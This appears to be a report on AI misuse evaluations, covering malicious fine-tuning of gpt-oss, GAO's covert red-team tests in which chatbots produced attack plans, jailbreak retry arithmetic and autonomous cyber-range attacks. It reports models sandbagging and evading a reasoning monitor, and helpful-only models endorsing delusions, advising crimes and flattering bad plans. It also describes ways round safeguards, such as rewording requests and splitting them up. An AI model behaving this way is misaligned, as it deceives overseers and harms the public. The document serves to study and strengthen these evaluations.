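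The rival models had received no malicious fine-tuning, so the comparison was between a worst-case gpt-oss and something closer to the ordinary versions of the others. This was a cautious way to answer OpenAI's question of how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers already had. With the same training, the rivals would probably have scored higher, and gpt-oss would have added even less. But the rivals' scores understate how dangerous those models were, because an attacker could have made them more capable.

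#### The cybersecurity results

Malicious training improved the model's hacking ability much less. OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and then tested it on professional-level challenges it had not seen. Its score rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

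The original model had never refused a hacking task in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser hardly helped either. The model didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to improve performance, and none added more than four percentage points.

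They also estimated that the model would need about 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching privately for flaws in published code might accept that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities of open models but would not substantially advance them, and this contributed to its decision to publish the weights. Wallace and colleagues warn about judging releases by marginal risk alone, because a series of open models, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step.

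### METR's review

OpenAI invited outside criticism of the method before it ran the final tests. One reviewer, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study. OpenAI also limited the review to suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days.

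METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but METR's table shows eight: five of seven on elicitation, two of six on additional tests, and one of three requests for information, but not the single suggestion about mitigations. The ninth may be one that METR considered only partly addressed.

In response to the review, OpenAI corrected an early version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, and retested all the models. The exercises with deliberate errors in protocols addressed another of the review's recommendations.

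The urgent request left unresolved was for clear criteria for rating a model "High". ProtocolQA seemed especially important to METR because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not share them, the reasons for them or how it registered them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much better gpt-oss would have had to perform for OpenAI to rate it "High".

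The Astra card makes this slightly clearer by giving an indicative threshold for each test, but it doesn't include a rule for combining them. Astra passed three of four tests and missed ProtocolQA, and OpenAI treats it as "High" as a precaution. In 2025, o3 had the same pattern of results on a similar set of tests, but OpenAI rated it below "High". The scores alone don't explain the different ratings. OpenAI also considers other evidence, such as expert testing and laboratory studies, which may explain them.

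The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about Anthropic in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreeing that Mythos 5.2 stayed below the company's higher biology threshold but asking what result would have crossed it. In one exercise, graders estimated that teams using Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without it, up from 8.4 days for teams using Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

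The review also left out better-resourced actors. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI did not consider whether this would create a risk. The start-up may intend no harm, but an attacker who downloads its model benefits from a larger budget than the threat model assumed.

### How the results have aged

The scores from August 2025 describe one model and its rivals at that time. *Open Technical Problems* put open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, but it relied on estimates from 2024 and 2025. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, still trail the closed ones by some months.

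Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed model from July 2025, as "High" in biology. If open models follow closed ones within a year, some probably matched it by the summer of 2026. The reassuring comparison between gpt-oss and o3 would then no longer apply to the most capable models an attacker can download.

The change in hacking skill is easier to document. Wallace and colleagues judged the best models of 2025 to be well below expert hackers. Thirteen months later, OpenAI gave Astra its highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical". OpenAI has also retired its internal capture-the-flag test because models now score too close to the maximum. Astra's weights are private, so attackers can't yet download a model this capable. But a developer preparing an open release today can't rely on the finding that malicious training adds little to hacking skill, because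 general weaknesses held gpt-oss back and newer models have fewer of them.

### Measuring the safety gap

The gpt-oss study reports ability and refusals separately. Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at the research organisation FAR.AI, multiply them to get a single figure:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The safety gap is the measure's value after removing the safeguards minus its value before. When Bowen and colleagues altered the Llama 3.1 model, its accuracy stayed at 64% while its compliance rose from 15% to 94%. Those figures come from a different set of questions, but as an illustration, multiplying accuracy by compliance would give about 0.10 before and 0.60 after, a gap of about 0.50.

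FAR.AI applied the measure to five Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. With their safeguards removed, the models mostly complied, and the larger ones answered more of the biology questions correctly, so the gap widened with model size.

The figure is better for comparing models than for judging how dangerous any one of them is. A model that complied with every request but guessed every answer would score about 0.25 on four-option questions. Multiplying compliance by accuracy also fails to account for a model that complies most readily on the subjects it knows least about. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their data sets are small and that they tried only two ways of removing safeguards. The "before" figure also comes from plain requests, so the gap would be smaller for an attacker with a working bypass.

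### Refusal mistaken for inability

The score of 0.0 on OpenAI's biology test was easy to interpret because the model refused everything. Occasional refusals by a helpful-only model are more likely to mislead evaluators. Anthropic found that its helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks, but believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. However, one refusal partway through a long task can cause the whole attempt to fail, so even a low refusal rate may lower the final score considerably.

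Testers can catch open refusals by counting them separately from wrong answers. METR asked OpenAI for refusal rates before and after the training, with each failure attributed to refusal or to lack of ability. Testers can also report the score twice, once counting refusals as wrong and once counting them as right. If both scores fall on the same side of the threshold, the refusals don't affect the verdict.

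Neither method detects sandbagging, in which a model deliberately answers poorly. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers, though it had caught nearly all of those from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it would sandbag unprompted. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably.

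An unexpected drop in a score is a reason to read the transcripts. On an older test of predicting which proteins bind, both versions of Astra scored 0.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. OpenAI read the transcripts and found that a label in the test software revealed how many answers were correct, which some interim versions had noticed. The label doesn't explain Astra's score, but it was one reason to retire the test.

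### Side effects of helpful-only training

Training a model never to refuse can also change its other behaviour. In 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme looked for such side effects in helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in two altered Qwen models. Four of the five endorsed users' delusions, possibly because they had been trained not to question what users told them. One of the Qwen models was often malicious unprompted, and advised users to commit crimes. Sonnet 4 occasionally expressed a wish for fewer restrictions. Sonnet 4.5 still refused many harmful requests, and often expressed regret after complying with others.

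To test whether the training was responsible, the researchers trained their own helpful-only models and found many of the same problems. Models trained on the same amount of harmless data did not become seriously misaligned.

The most important finding for misuse tests is that the helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often than the ordinary version when given a reason to. The researchers gave models a goal, and then information suggesting that a high score on an arithmetic test would interfere with that goal. The ordinary Opus 4.5 tended to recognise the situation as a test and reject the premise. The other helpful-only models underperformed no more than their ordinary counterparts. A capability test would rarely include such a conflict on purpose, but a long role-play about an attacker's plans could create one by accident.

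Excessive agreement can also distort an uplift study. If a helpful-only model praises a bad plan, a novice may follow it and fail where a more critical assistant would have helped. The experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 found that it offered optimistic plans and dismissed real obstacles until challenged. Anthropic suspects that this fault is worse in the helpful-only version than in the released one. If so, the test without safeguards may have understated how much help a person could get by bypassing the released model's safeguards.

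These effects vary with how the developer makes the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the helpful-only GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, all in a few narrow areas such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and showed no general tendency toward misalignment. The fellowship researchers reduced several of the problems by also training models on a written description of a consistent character, but their models still flattered users, and one variant sandbagged more than before.

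Exam scores won't reveal most of the changes caused by removing a model's safeguards, since the model can keep all its scientific knowledge but lose its willingness to disagree. Testers should therefore also give the versions with and without safeguards harmless tasks that require judgement, such as criticising a flawed research plan, and compare the answers.

### Weak elicitation

Even a model with no refusals and no side effects can score too low if the testers didn't bring out its full ability. OpenAI describes its results for Astra as a lower bound because better prompts, longer attempts or further training might raise the scores. The gpt-oss study had the same limitation despite its budget. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and did not try to restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

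The researchers looked for signs that the filtering had made a difference. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology training data for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. With their refusals removed, the two models did about equally well on biology. An attacker might therefore gain little from restoring that data, although the researchers didn't test this directly.

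Testers can detect weak elicitation by plotting the score against the effort spent. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, they stopped too soon. METR requested such plots. In biology, OpenAI found that having copies of the model vote on an answer brought no improvement, however many copies it used, though another technique might still have helped. In cybersecurity, the score kept rising as the model made more attempts, which is why the estimate of 367 tries matters.

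Differences between users are another warning sign. Two of the chemists who assessed Mythos 5.1 rated it comparable to a knowledgeable expert. A third gave it 0 on a scale of 0 to 4, meaning it offered nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search. They may have had different standards or asked about different problems, but some may have been better at getting useful answers. Anthropic's science fellows reported that they needed their expertise to phrase questions well. The average of such ratings describes a typical user, so for a worst-case estimate, testers should look at what the most successful user did and see whether others can repeat it.

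*Open Technical Problems* notes that the results of malicious fine-tuning can change with the training data and technical settings, and that trying every combination would cost too much. One unsuccessful training run is therefore weak evidence that the model can't learn the skill. A negative result is stronger evidence if the testers report how many approaches they tried and how much the results varied.

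### Performance lost through a bypass

The errors described so far mostly make a model look less dangerous than it is. But a helpful-only score can overstate what attackers get from a hosted product, because bypassing the safeguards may reduce the quality of the answer. Someone who disguises a request may get a good answer to the disguised version that is little help with the real question. A novice who splits a task into innocent-looking parts may not know which parts to ask for or how to put the answers together.

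Wallace and colleagues used the helpful-only o3 to represent what an attacker could get from the closed model by either method. They call this an upper bound, which is reasonable, but they didn't measure how far below it a real bypass would fall. In a hypothetical case, a helpful-only model scores 80, a bypass works half the time, and the answers it produces score 50. If failed attempts score 0, the average attempt scores 25. An attacker who keeps trying can get an answer that scores 50, but not 80.

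The same loss may have affected the comparison with rival open models. On the long-form biology questions, OpenAI trained the refusals out of gpt-oss but used bypasses and repeated sampling to get answers from other models that refused. If the bypasses made those answers worse, the rivals scored lower than their knowledge would have allowed. The comparison would have been fairer if OpenAI had trained the refusals out of every open-weight model, as an attacker who had downloaded them could.

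Testers can use harmless questions to estimate how much bypassing a model's safeguards reduces its capability. They ask difficult questions with known answers, first plainly and then through the bypass, and check whether accuracy drops. Experts should also grade the model's answers to harmful questions for correctness, because a reply that looks compliant may be useless.

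## Testing a system as the public gets it

Testers who attack a finished product don't need to estimate how much bypassing the safeguards degrades the answers, because they see the same degraded answers an attacker would. But their result depends heavily on which version of the service they used, how hard they tried, whether the company knew about the test, and when they gave up. Two competent teams can make these choices differently and report opposite findings about the same chatbot.

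### The app and the developer interface

Companies usually offer a hosted model in at least two forms. The consumer app is a website or phone program where people type questions. The developer interface, or API, lets programmers send requests from their own software. The app normally adds the company's standing instructions, and often web search, a memory of earlier conversations and extra filters. API customers can usually write their own standing instructions and send thousands of requests automatically.

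Researchers who need many answers tend to use the API, which often also lets them fix the exact version of the model. Their results may not hold for the app, and the error can go in either direction. The app's instructions may make the model more cautious, while its search tool may supply a fact that the model would otherwise get wrong.

Testers should choose between the API and the app based on the attacker they have in mind. A fraudster who wants ten thousand personalised messages will probably automate the work through the API, whereas someone planning a single crime is more likely to use the app. Testers also need to record the date, the subscription plan and the settings, because a company can change the model or the filters behind an app overnight.

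### Ordinary users and attackers

Evaluators should report results for ordinary users and determined attackers separately, because an average hides how often the product fails under attack. For example, if a product fails on none of 950 ordinary requests and 25 of 50 serious attacks, its overall failure rate is 2.5%, but the rate is 0% for ordinary users and 50% for attackers.

A professional tester can write like a beginner but can't easily forget which approaches tend to work. If the attacker profile specifies a novice, a test with actual novices is therefore more convincing than one in which experts imitate them.

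### Covert and announced tests

In an announced test, the company knows who the testers are, so it can give them its logs, explain which safeguard stopped a request, and keep its monitoring staff from closing their accounts. It can also treat them differently from the public, for example by exempting their accounts from a filter or repairing a known weakness the week before.

Covert testers sign up like any other customer, so the company can't prepare for them and its account monitoring performs as it normally would. But a ban can end the test at an arbitrary point, and testers can't always tell a safeguard from a technical fault. The method also raises several ethical problems, one of which is that the company may waste time investigating a tester it mistakes for a criminal.

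As a compromise, a few senior people at the company could agree to a test within some period, without learning the dates or the accounts, and nobody would tell the monitoring staff. Afterwards, the testers would identify their accounts and the company would supply the logs. Firms that hire outsiders to break into their networks have long used arrangements like this, and the same approach would suit AI companies that want to know whether their monitoring works.

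Whether or not the test is covert, the evaluator has to decide how a ban affects the score. Ending the test at the first ban represents an attacker with one account, while letting testers open new accounts, and counting the time and money this takes, represents a more persistent attacker. Clymer and colleagues propose a method that spares testers' accounts, but it needs the company's cooperation, so the test cannot be fully covert.

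### The GAO's tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok after Senator Maggie Hassan asked it to examine malicious uses of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), completed in October and released in November, describes two scenarios that investigators chose after discussions with experts: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm.

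The investigators picked the four most-used platforms and randomly assigned two to each scenario. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes that they tested each platform once, so the study consists of four tests. The published results refer to the platforms only as A to D.

All four platforms provided a method of attack and specific targets in a major US city, though each at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended the account. Both platforms in the bombing scenario suggested an exact date and time. In the grid scenario, one suggested a season and the other gave no timing. Each platform took less than 12 hours to produce its plan.

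*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the report, gives more detail on the method. The investigators used individual accounts and posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They started on free plans, then paid for subscriptions to Claude, Gemini and Grok to get higher usage limits. They planned to stop a test as soon as a platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

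The GAO's investigators began with prompts drawn from published sources, which failed on all four platforms. Every company would have passed a test limited to those prompts. The investigators got the plans because they were free to go beyond the list, as an attacker would be. This supports Anthropic's warning about fixed collections of attacks.

#### Who judged the plans viable

The GAO made the judgement itself, with expert help. Its investigators consulted a bomb squad commander from a big-city fire department and, according to Brinsa, a director at an association of electric companies who works on keeping operations running. The investigators also visited suggested locations, found and photographed suggested materials, and checked whether buying them would trigger a report to the authorities. They did not build a device, and they could not verify every step because of safety and time constraints.

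"Viable" meant only that someone "would likely be able to carry out plans made with the information provided". An attempt could still fail because of the police, the weather or the attacker's own mistakes.

The site visits found errors that nobody would have noticed on a screen. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one platform had put roads in the wrong place, and that high walls at another site would have made the targets hard to see. The GAO did not think these errors made the plans unworkable. An attacker could also have found them by visiting the sites, though each visit takes time and risks attracting attention.

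#### What four tests can establish

The tests show that people posing as ordinary customers could get attack plans from all four products, which is the most important thing to know about a safeguard meant to prevent that. One success is enough to show that this is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often it happens.

If each test had a probability *s* of success, four successes in a row would have probability *s*⁴, which falls below 5% only when *s* is below about 47%. Four successes out of four are therefore consistent with a method that works only about half the time. Even this calculation treats the platforms and scenarios as interchangeable, which they are not, and there is only one result for each platform.

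The design also rules out ranking the platforms. None of them faced both scenarios, so a difference between two platforms could come from the product, the subject or luck. Readers also don't know which company is which. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Anthropic objected to the comparison between models.

The tests also don't measure uplift, because nobody planned the same attacks without a chatbot. The web summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that the information wasn't new, and says the danger is the platforms' ability to turn it into a plan within hours rather than weeks or months. That may well be right, but the time saved is an estimate. The investigators' experience also matters, because they posed as people who knew little about AI but were professionals with experts to call on. GAO warns that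 the time needed could vary with the topic and the user.

Senator Hassan said the finding showed that a terrorist could log on and leave with a "concrete playbook" in under 12 hours. That fairly describes what the investigators got, though a real terrorist might have needed more time or given up. Kevin Walsh, who directs IT and cybersecurity audits at the GAO, told FedScoop that working out the motive behind a question is "currently beyond this technology". His claim goes further than the tests, which show only that the safeguards of spring 2026 failed to do so in four cases.

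All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. Google pointed out that the GAO had tested earlier models. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but said it couldn't verify the findings. ABC News reports that the GAO shared its findings with companies that asked. The obvious way to find out whether the improvements worked is to repeat the tests on the current products, running each platform several times in both scenarios. Three runs of each combination would require at least 24 tests, six times as many as the GAO carried out.

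### Judging whether an answer is useful

People who know the subject should score a product test by whether each answer would help the attacker in the profile. This is a stricter standard than counting refusals, which is the quickest method but can mislead. A product may refuse politely and then supply most of what the user wanted, or agree to help and supply nothing useful.

Graders need a written definition of success before they see any answers. It should specify how complete and accurate an answer must be, and whether the attacker could spot and repair its mistakes. At least two experts should grade each important answer without knowing which product it came from. Mixing in answers with planted errors shows whether the experts notice faults, and mixing in answers from ordinary reference works shows whether they rate a chatbot's answers any higher.

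An automated grader can handle the volume of answers that experts can't, provided that experts check a sample of its verdicts. The sample should include answers marked harmless, because checking only those marked harmful won't reveal the harmful answers that the grader missed. If it misses one harmful answer in twenty, the product will seem safer than it is.

A system can pass or fail the same test depending on whether evaluators grade each response or the final result. Brinsa reports that OpenAI, in its letter to the GAO, said it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policy. The GAO looked at what its investigators had obtained by the end and found a viable plan. Both findings can be correct, because those three responses may have been enough, or the useful information may have been spread across responses that broke no rule.

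Walsh told FedScoop that a company he did not name had reviewed more than 300 of the GAO's prompts. By its count, the model gave harmless answers to about a third, refused about a third, and redirected the rest towards something less harmful. Those figures make the safeguards look excellent, but Walsh said the investigators still got what they were after.

An attacker can spread a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests, so tests that score each request on its own will miss it. Evaluators should therefore grade the whole conversation as well as the individual replies. If the attacker would use several conversations, evaluators should grade everything the attacker has obtained by the end of the last one.

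### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A low failure rate is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with the same chance *q*, and that attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

The table applies this to two hypothetical products, one that fails 1.4% of the time and one that fails 5.7% of the time.

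| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 13% | 51% | 94% |
| 5.7% | 44% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

On a single attempt, the second product is about four times as likely to fail as the first. After 50 attempts it is less than twice as likely to have failed, and after 200 the difference hardly matters. Comparing single attempts is therefore most informative about attackers who give up quickly.

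The evaluator has to say whether an attempt is a message, a conversation, a day's work or something else. OpenAI counted three substandard responses in 325, a rate below 1% per response, whereas the GAO's investigators succeeded in their one test of ChatGPT, a rate of 100% per test. The formula gives a meaningless result if it combines a rate per message with a number of conversations.

#### Why attempts are not independent

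The formula, which assumes independent attempts, overestimated the success rate in Anthropic's prompt-injection results for GPT-5.6 Sol. With a 3.1% chance per attempt, it predicts that at least one of fifteen attempts would succeed about 38% of the time, but the measured rate was 20.0%.

The most likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. If a product complies 70% of the time with 2% of harmful requests and never with the rest, its average failure rate is 1.4%. An attacker who would accept any harmful answer, and picks a new request at random each time, has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, as in the table. An attacker who needs the answer to a particular question and asks it 50 times has about a 2% chance, because he can succeed only if that question is among the vulnerable 2%.

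Learning has the opposite effect, because a person who studies each refusal may do better next time. If the chance of success starts at 1.4% and rises by a fifth of a percentage point with every attempt, 50 attempts succeed about 96% of the time instead of 51%. Once an attacker finds a bypass that works on many requests, later attempts succeed far more often than 1.4% of the time, both for him and for anyone he tells.

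Testers can avoid relying on the formula by making the repeated attempts themselves. They should take a sample of harmful goals, try each one up to the number of times set in the attacker profile, and plot the share of goals achieved after one attempt, ten, fifty and so on. The curve then reflects both the goals that remain hard to achieve after many attempts and what testers learn from earlier attempts. This takes more work than running through a list of prompts once, which is probably why single-attempt figures are so common.

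#### The effect of bans

Bans limit the number of attempts, but only if they come in time. Suppose each attempt succeeds with chance *q* and otherwise gets the account closed with chance *b*. An attacker who keeps using one account until something happens will succeed before the ban with probability:

*q* / (*q* + *b*)

If *b* is 5%, about 22% of such attackers succeed against the product that fails 1.4% of the time, down from 51% for 50 attempts without bans. For the product that fails 5.7% of the time, the figure is 53%. The ban greatly reduces the share of attackers who succeed in both cases.

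Banning accounts does less against someone with spares. Three accounts, each used until the company closes it, bring the chance of success against the first product back up to about 52%. The value of a ban therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account and whether the company recognises a returning user. If signing up takes only a new email address, bans make little difference. They make more difference if each account requires a verified identity or a new payment card, though criminals can buy stolen ones.

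The delay matters as much as the rate. In the GAO's tests, one company suspended the covert account only after the testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after, and the GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or an error. A ban at that point might still have led to a report to the police, and it would stop the attacker from coming back for more help, but the attacker would already have the plan. So *b* in the formula was close to zero while it mattered.

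#### What a clean record proves

Sometimes no attempt succeeds. If testers make *n* independent attempts and all fail, the true failure rate could still be above zero, and the usual way to express this is a 95% upper limit. It is the highest rate at which a clean record would still occur at least 5% of the time:

(1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *q* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to all 300 of Anthropic's election requests, which is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 1% on requests of that kind. A product with a 1% failure rate would fail at least once for almost 40% of attackers who made 50 independent attempts. To be equally confident that fewer than 1% of such attackers would succeed, testers would need about 15,000 attempts without a failure.

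The limit applies only to the attacks that the testers tried. If 300 plain requests all fail, that provides no information about a skilled attacker's chances. The attempts must also be reasonably different from one another. If the 300 were rewordings of ten questions, and the product always treated rewordings alike, the testers would effectively have made only ten attempts, and the upper limit would be about 26%.

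### Why public rankings disagree

Several organisations now publish regular comparisons of how well products resist misuse, using different measures. FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in August 2026, gives the cost of bypassing a product's safeguards. In December 2026, Gray Swan, a security start-up, published a tracker that gives the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, published the same month, also counts how often a model refuses harmless requests.

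A product can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. In the invented figures below, the expected price is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success, assuming independent attempts.

| Product | Chance of a break per attempt | Cost per attempt | Expected price of a break | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | $1 | $200 | 15% |
| B | 4% | $80 | $2,000 | 9% |
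| C | 2% | $10 | $500 | 1% |

Product A is the least likely to be broken in a single attempt. But attempts against it are cheap, perhaps because an attacker can automate them, so it costs the least to break. Product B is broken eight times as often as Product A per attempt, yet it costs the most to break. This could happen if only attacks written by a skilled person have any chance, or if the company closes accounts so quickly that attackers must buy a new one after most failed attempts. Product C ranks first if the index adds the two error rates, because its total is the lowest.

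A price is easier to relate to an attacker profile than a probability is. A $2,000 bypass would discourage a lone fraudster hoping to make a few hundred dollars, but not a gang with $50,000 to spend. The figure needs an explanation of what the money buys, because a bypass that works once on one question is worth far less than one that works on everything. If the first buyer posts the method online, others can also use it for free until the company fixes the weakness.

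The single-attempt rate is easier to measure and to repeat after each update, so it is useful for seeing whether a product is getting better or worse. But it depends heavily on which attacks the testers include. Adding a hundred weak attacks lowers the rate for every product without making any of them safer. The choice of subjects can also change how products rank, because a model may have strong safeguards for biology and almost none for fraud.

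If an evaluation didn't count refusals of harmless requests, a product that refused everything would come first on both other measures. It would also be useless to the chemistry teachers and security staff who ask about dangerous things for good reasons, and some of them would move to a product with weaker safeguards. But there is no neutral way to weigh harmful answers against needless refusals. If the index in the example counted each harmful answer as ten times as bad as a needless refusal, product A would overtake product C on the same data, with 20 penalty points to C's 21.

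## Setting the other test conditions: users, tools, targets and defenders

"Worst case" is a poor label for a test that is severe in one respect and mild in another. For example, a test might remove a model's safeguards but give the model to beginners who don't know what to ask it, or it might keep every safeguard on but attack an undefended network. Besides the safeguards, an evaluator has at least six conditions to set.

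| Setting | Harder for the attacker | Easier for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| User skill | A beginner who can't spot a wrong answer | A specialist who can correct the model |
| Tools and computing budget | A chat window with a low usage limit | Purpose-built attack software and a large budget |
| Target realism | A well-built system with no known way in | A simplified system in which testers planted a weakness |
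| Active defence | Staff who watch for intruders and respond | Nobody watching |
| Starting access | Outside, with no password | Inside, or holding a stolen password |
| Time | One afternoon | Weeks, with unlimited attempts |

Changing one of these test conditions can alter a result as much as changing the model. Booz Allen, an American consultancy, had models attack a live network and scored them from network traffic and system logs, not from the models' own accounts. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, four models took full control of the network when they started with a stolen employee password, but only Claude Mythos did so without one.

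Tools made a large difference too. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18 with a score of 13, compared with 80 for Mythos, but the ranking no longer held once Booz Allen paired Sonnet 5 with a cheap piece of attack software. Tools also affect scores outside misuse testing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of reasoning games, with one set-up and 98.6% with another, at the same level of effort. The better set-up, which cost about a third less to run, let the model keep its earlier reasoning from one request to the next, as Willison explains.

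### Three kinds of evaluation and the attackers they represent

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* divides misuse evaluations into automated tests, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials. Each represents a different attacker, even if the evaluator didn't choose that attacker deliberately.

In an automated test, the model works without human help. An exam written by specialists represents someone who can already phrase a precise technical question, which few beginners can do. A test where the model carries out a whole task represents an attacker who sets a goal, pays for the computing and leaves the rest to the model. The security company Irregular runs tests of the second kind. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges built on real systems, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Automated tests are easy to repeat,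 but they leave out the back-and-forth between a person and a model.

In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker, so the test represents a skilled professional with limited time. Some specialize in defeating safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, needed six hours to find a bypass that worked generally against the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not verify the final version. Others are experts in the harm itself. OpenAI reports that in expert-led tests without production safeguards, Astra used previously unknown flaws to run code of its choosing in hardened web browsers. The results of both kinds of test depend heavily on which experts take part.

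A human uplift trial represents only the kinds of users the researchers recruit. It is the most direct measure of what the model adds because it compares people who have the model with people who don't. In a March 2026 trial described in the taxonomy, beginners with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on written biosecurity tasks as beginners with only internet search. These trials are slow and expensive, and paid volunteers may give up sooner than a determined criminal.

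Results from one kind of evaluation don't convert easily into another. An expert working with a model can do better than the model alone by catching its mistakes, while a beginner may do worse by following a wrong answer or never asking the right question.

### AISI's Zero Energy test

AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into and move through by itself. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) gives the results from its hardest range so far. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

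Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, excluding a twelfth run lost to an unrelated technical fault. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run, which cost $50.

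Some of the test's settings were harsher than a real attack would be, and others were milder.

| Setting | In Zero Energy | Likely effect on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Cyber safeguards disabled | Up, compared with the public product |
| User skill | No human help after a high-level goal | Down, compared with an expert working alongside the model |
| Tools | No internet access | Down |
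| Target | Hardened, with no planted way in, but small and without cloud systems or real users | Down for the hardening; unclear for the rest |
| Active defence | Automated controls, but no security team | Up |
| Starting access | More internal access than intended, but no login details | Up |
| Time | Long enough for runs of many hours | Up, if a real intruder would have less time |

The disabled safeguards matter most when assessing the public product. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to bypass the cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure can't be combined with AISI's to give a success rate for attacks using the public product. A 15-hour attack involves many requests, so refusals could stop it at many points, but an attacker could reword a request after each refusal.

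The lack of a security team probably helped the models a good deal, since a watchful team would have 15 hours to notice an intrusion that takes that long. The test therefore doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do damage on a network where people respond to intrusions.

A misconfiguration let the models reach more of the internal systems at the start than AISI had planned, so AISI treats the runs as if an attacker already had a foothold. It is unknown how much the extra access helped the models. The next version of the range will test starting outside the network and starting inside it separately. AISI's earlier ranges also began at the point of initial network access, so the error made Zero Energy more like them than its designers intended.

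The hardening made the test more difficult for the models. AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. In earlier ranges the testers had deliberately left a weak route in, but here the models had to find their own. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its ranges before. The effect of the network's small size is less clear, because the models had less to search but also fewer ways in and no employees to trick.

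Comparing results with AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, shows how much the target matters. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol later came close to finishing it, according to The Decoder, but scored zero on Zero Energy. Either result alone would give a misleading picture of Sol's abilities. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded on Zero Energy with more time, more computing power or different instructions.

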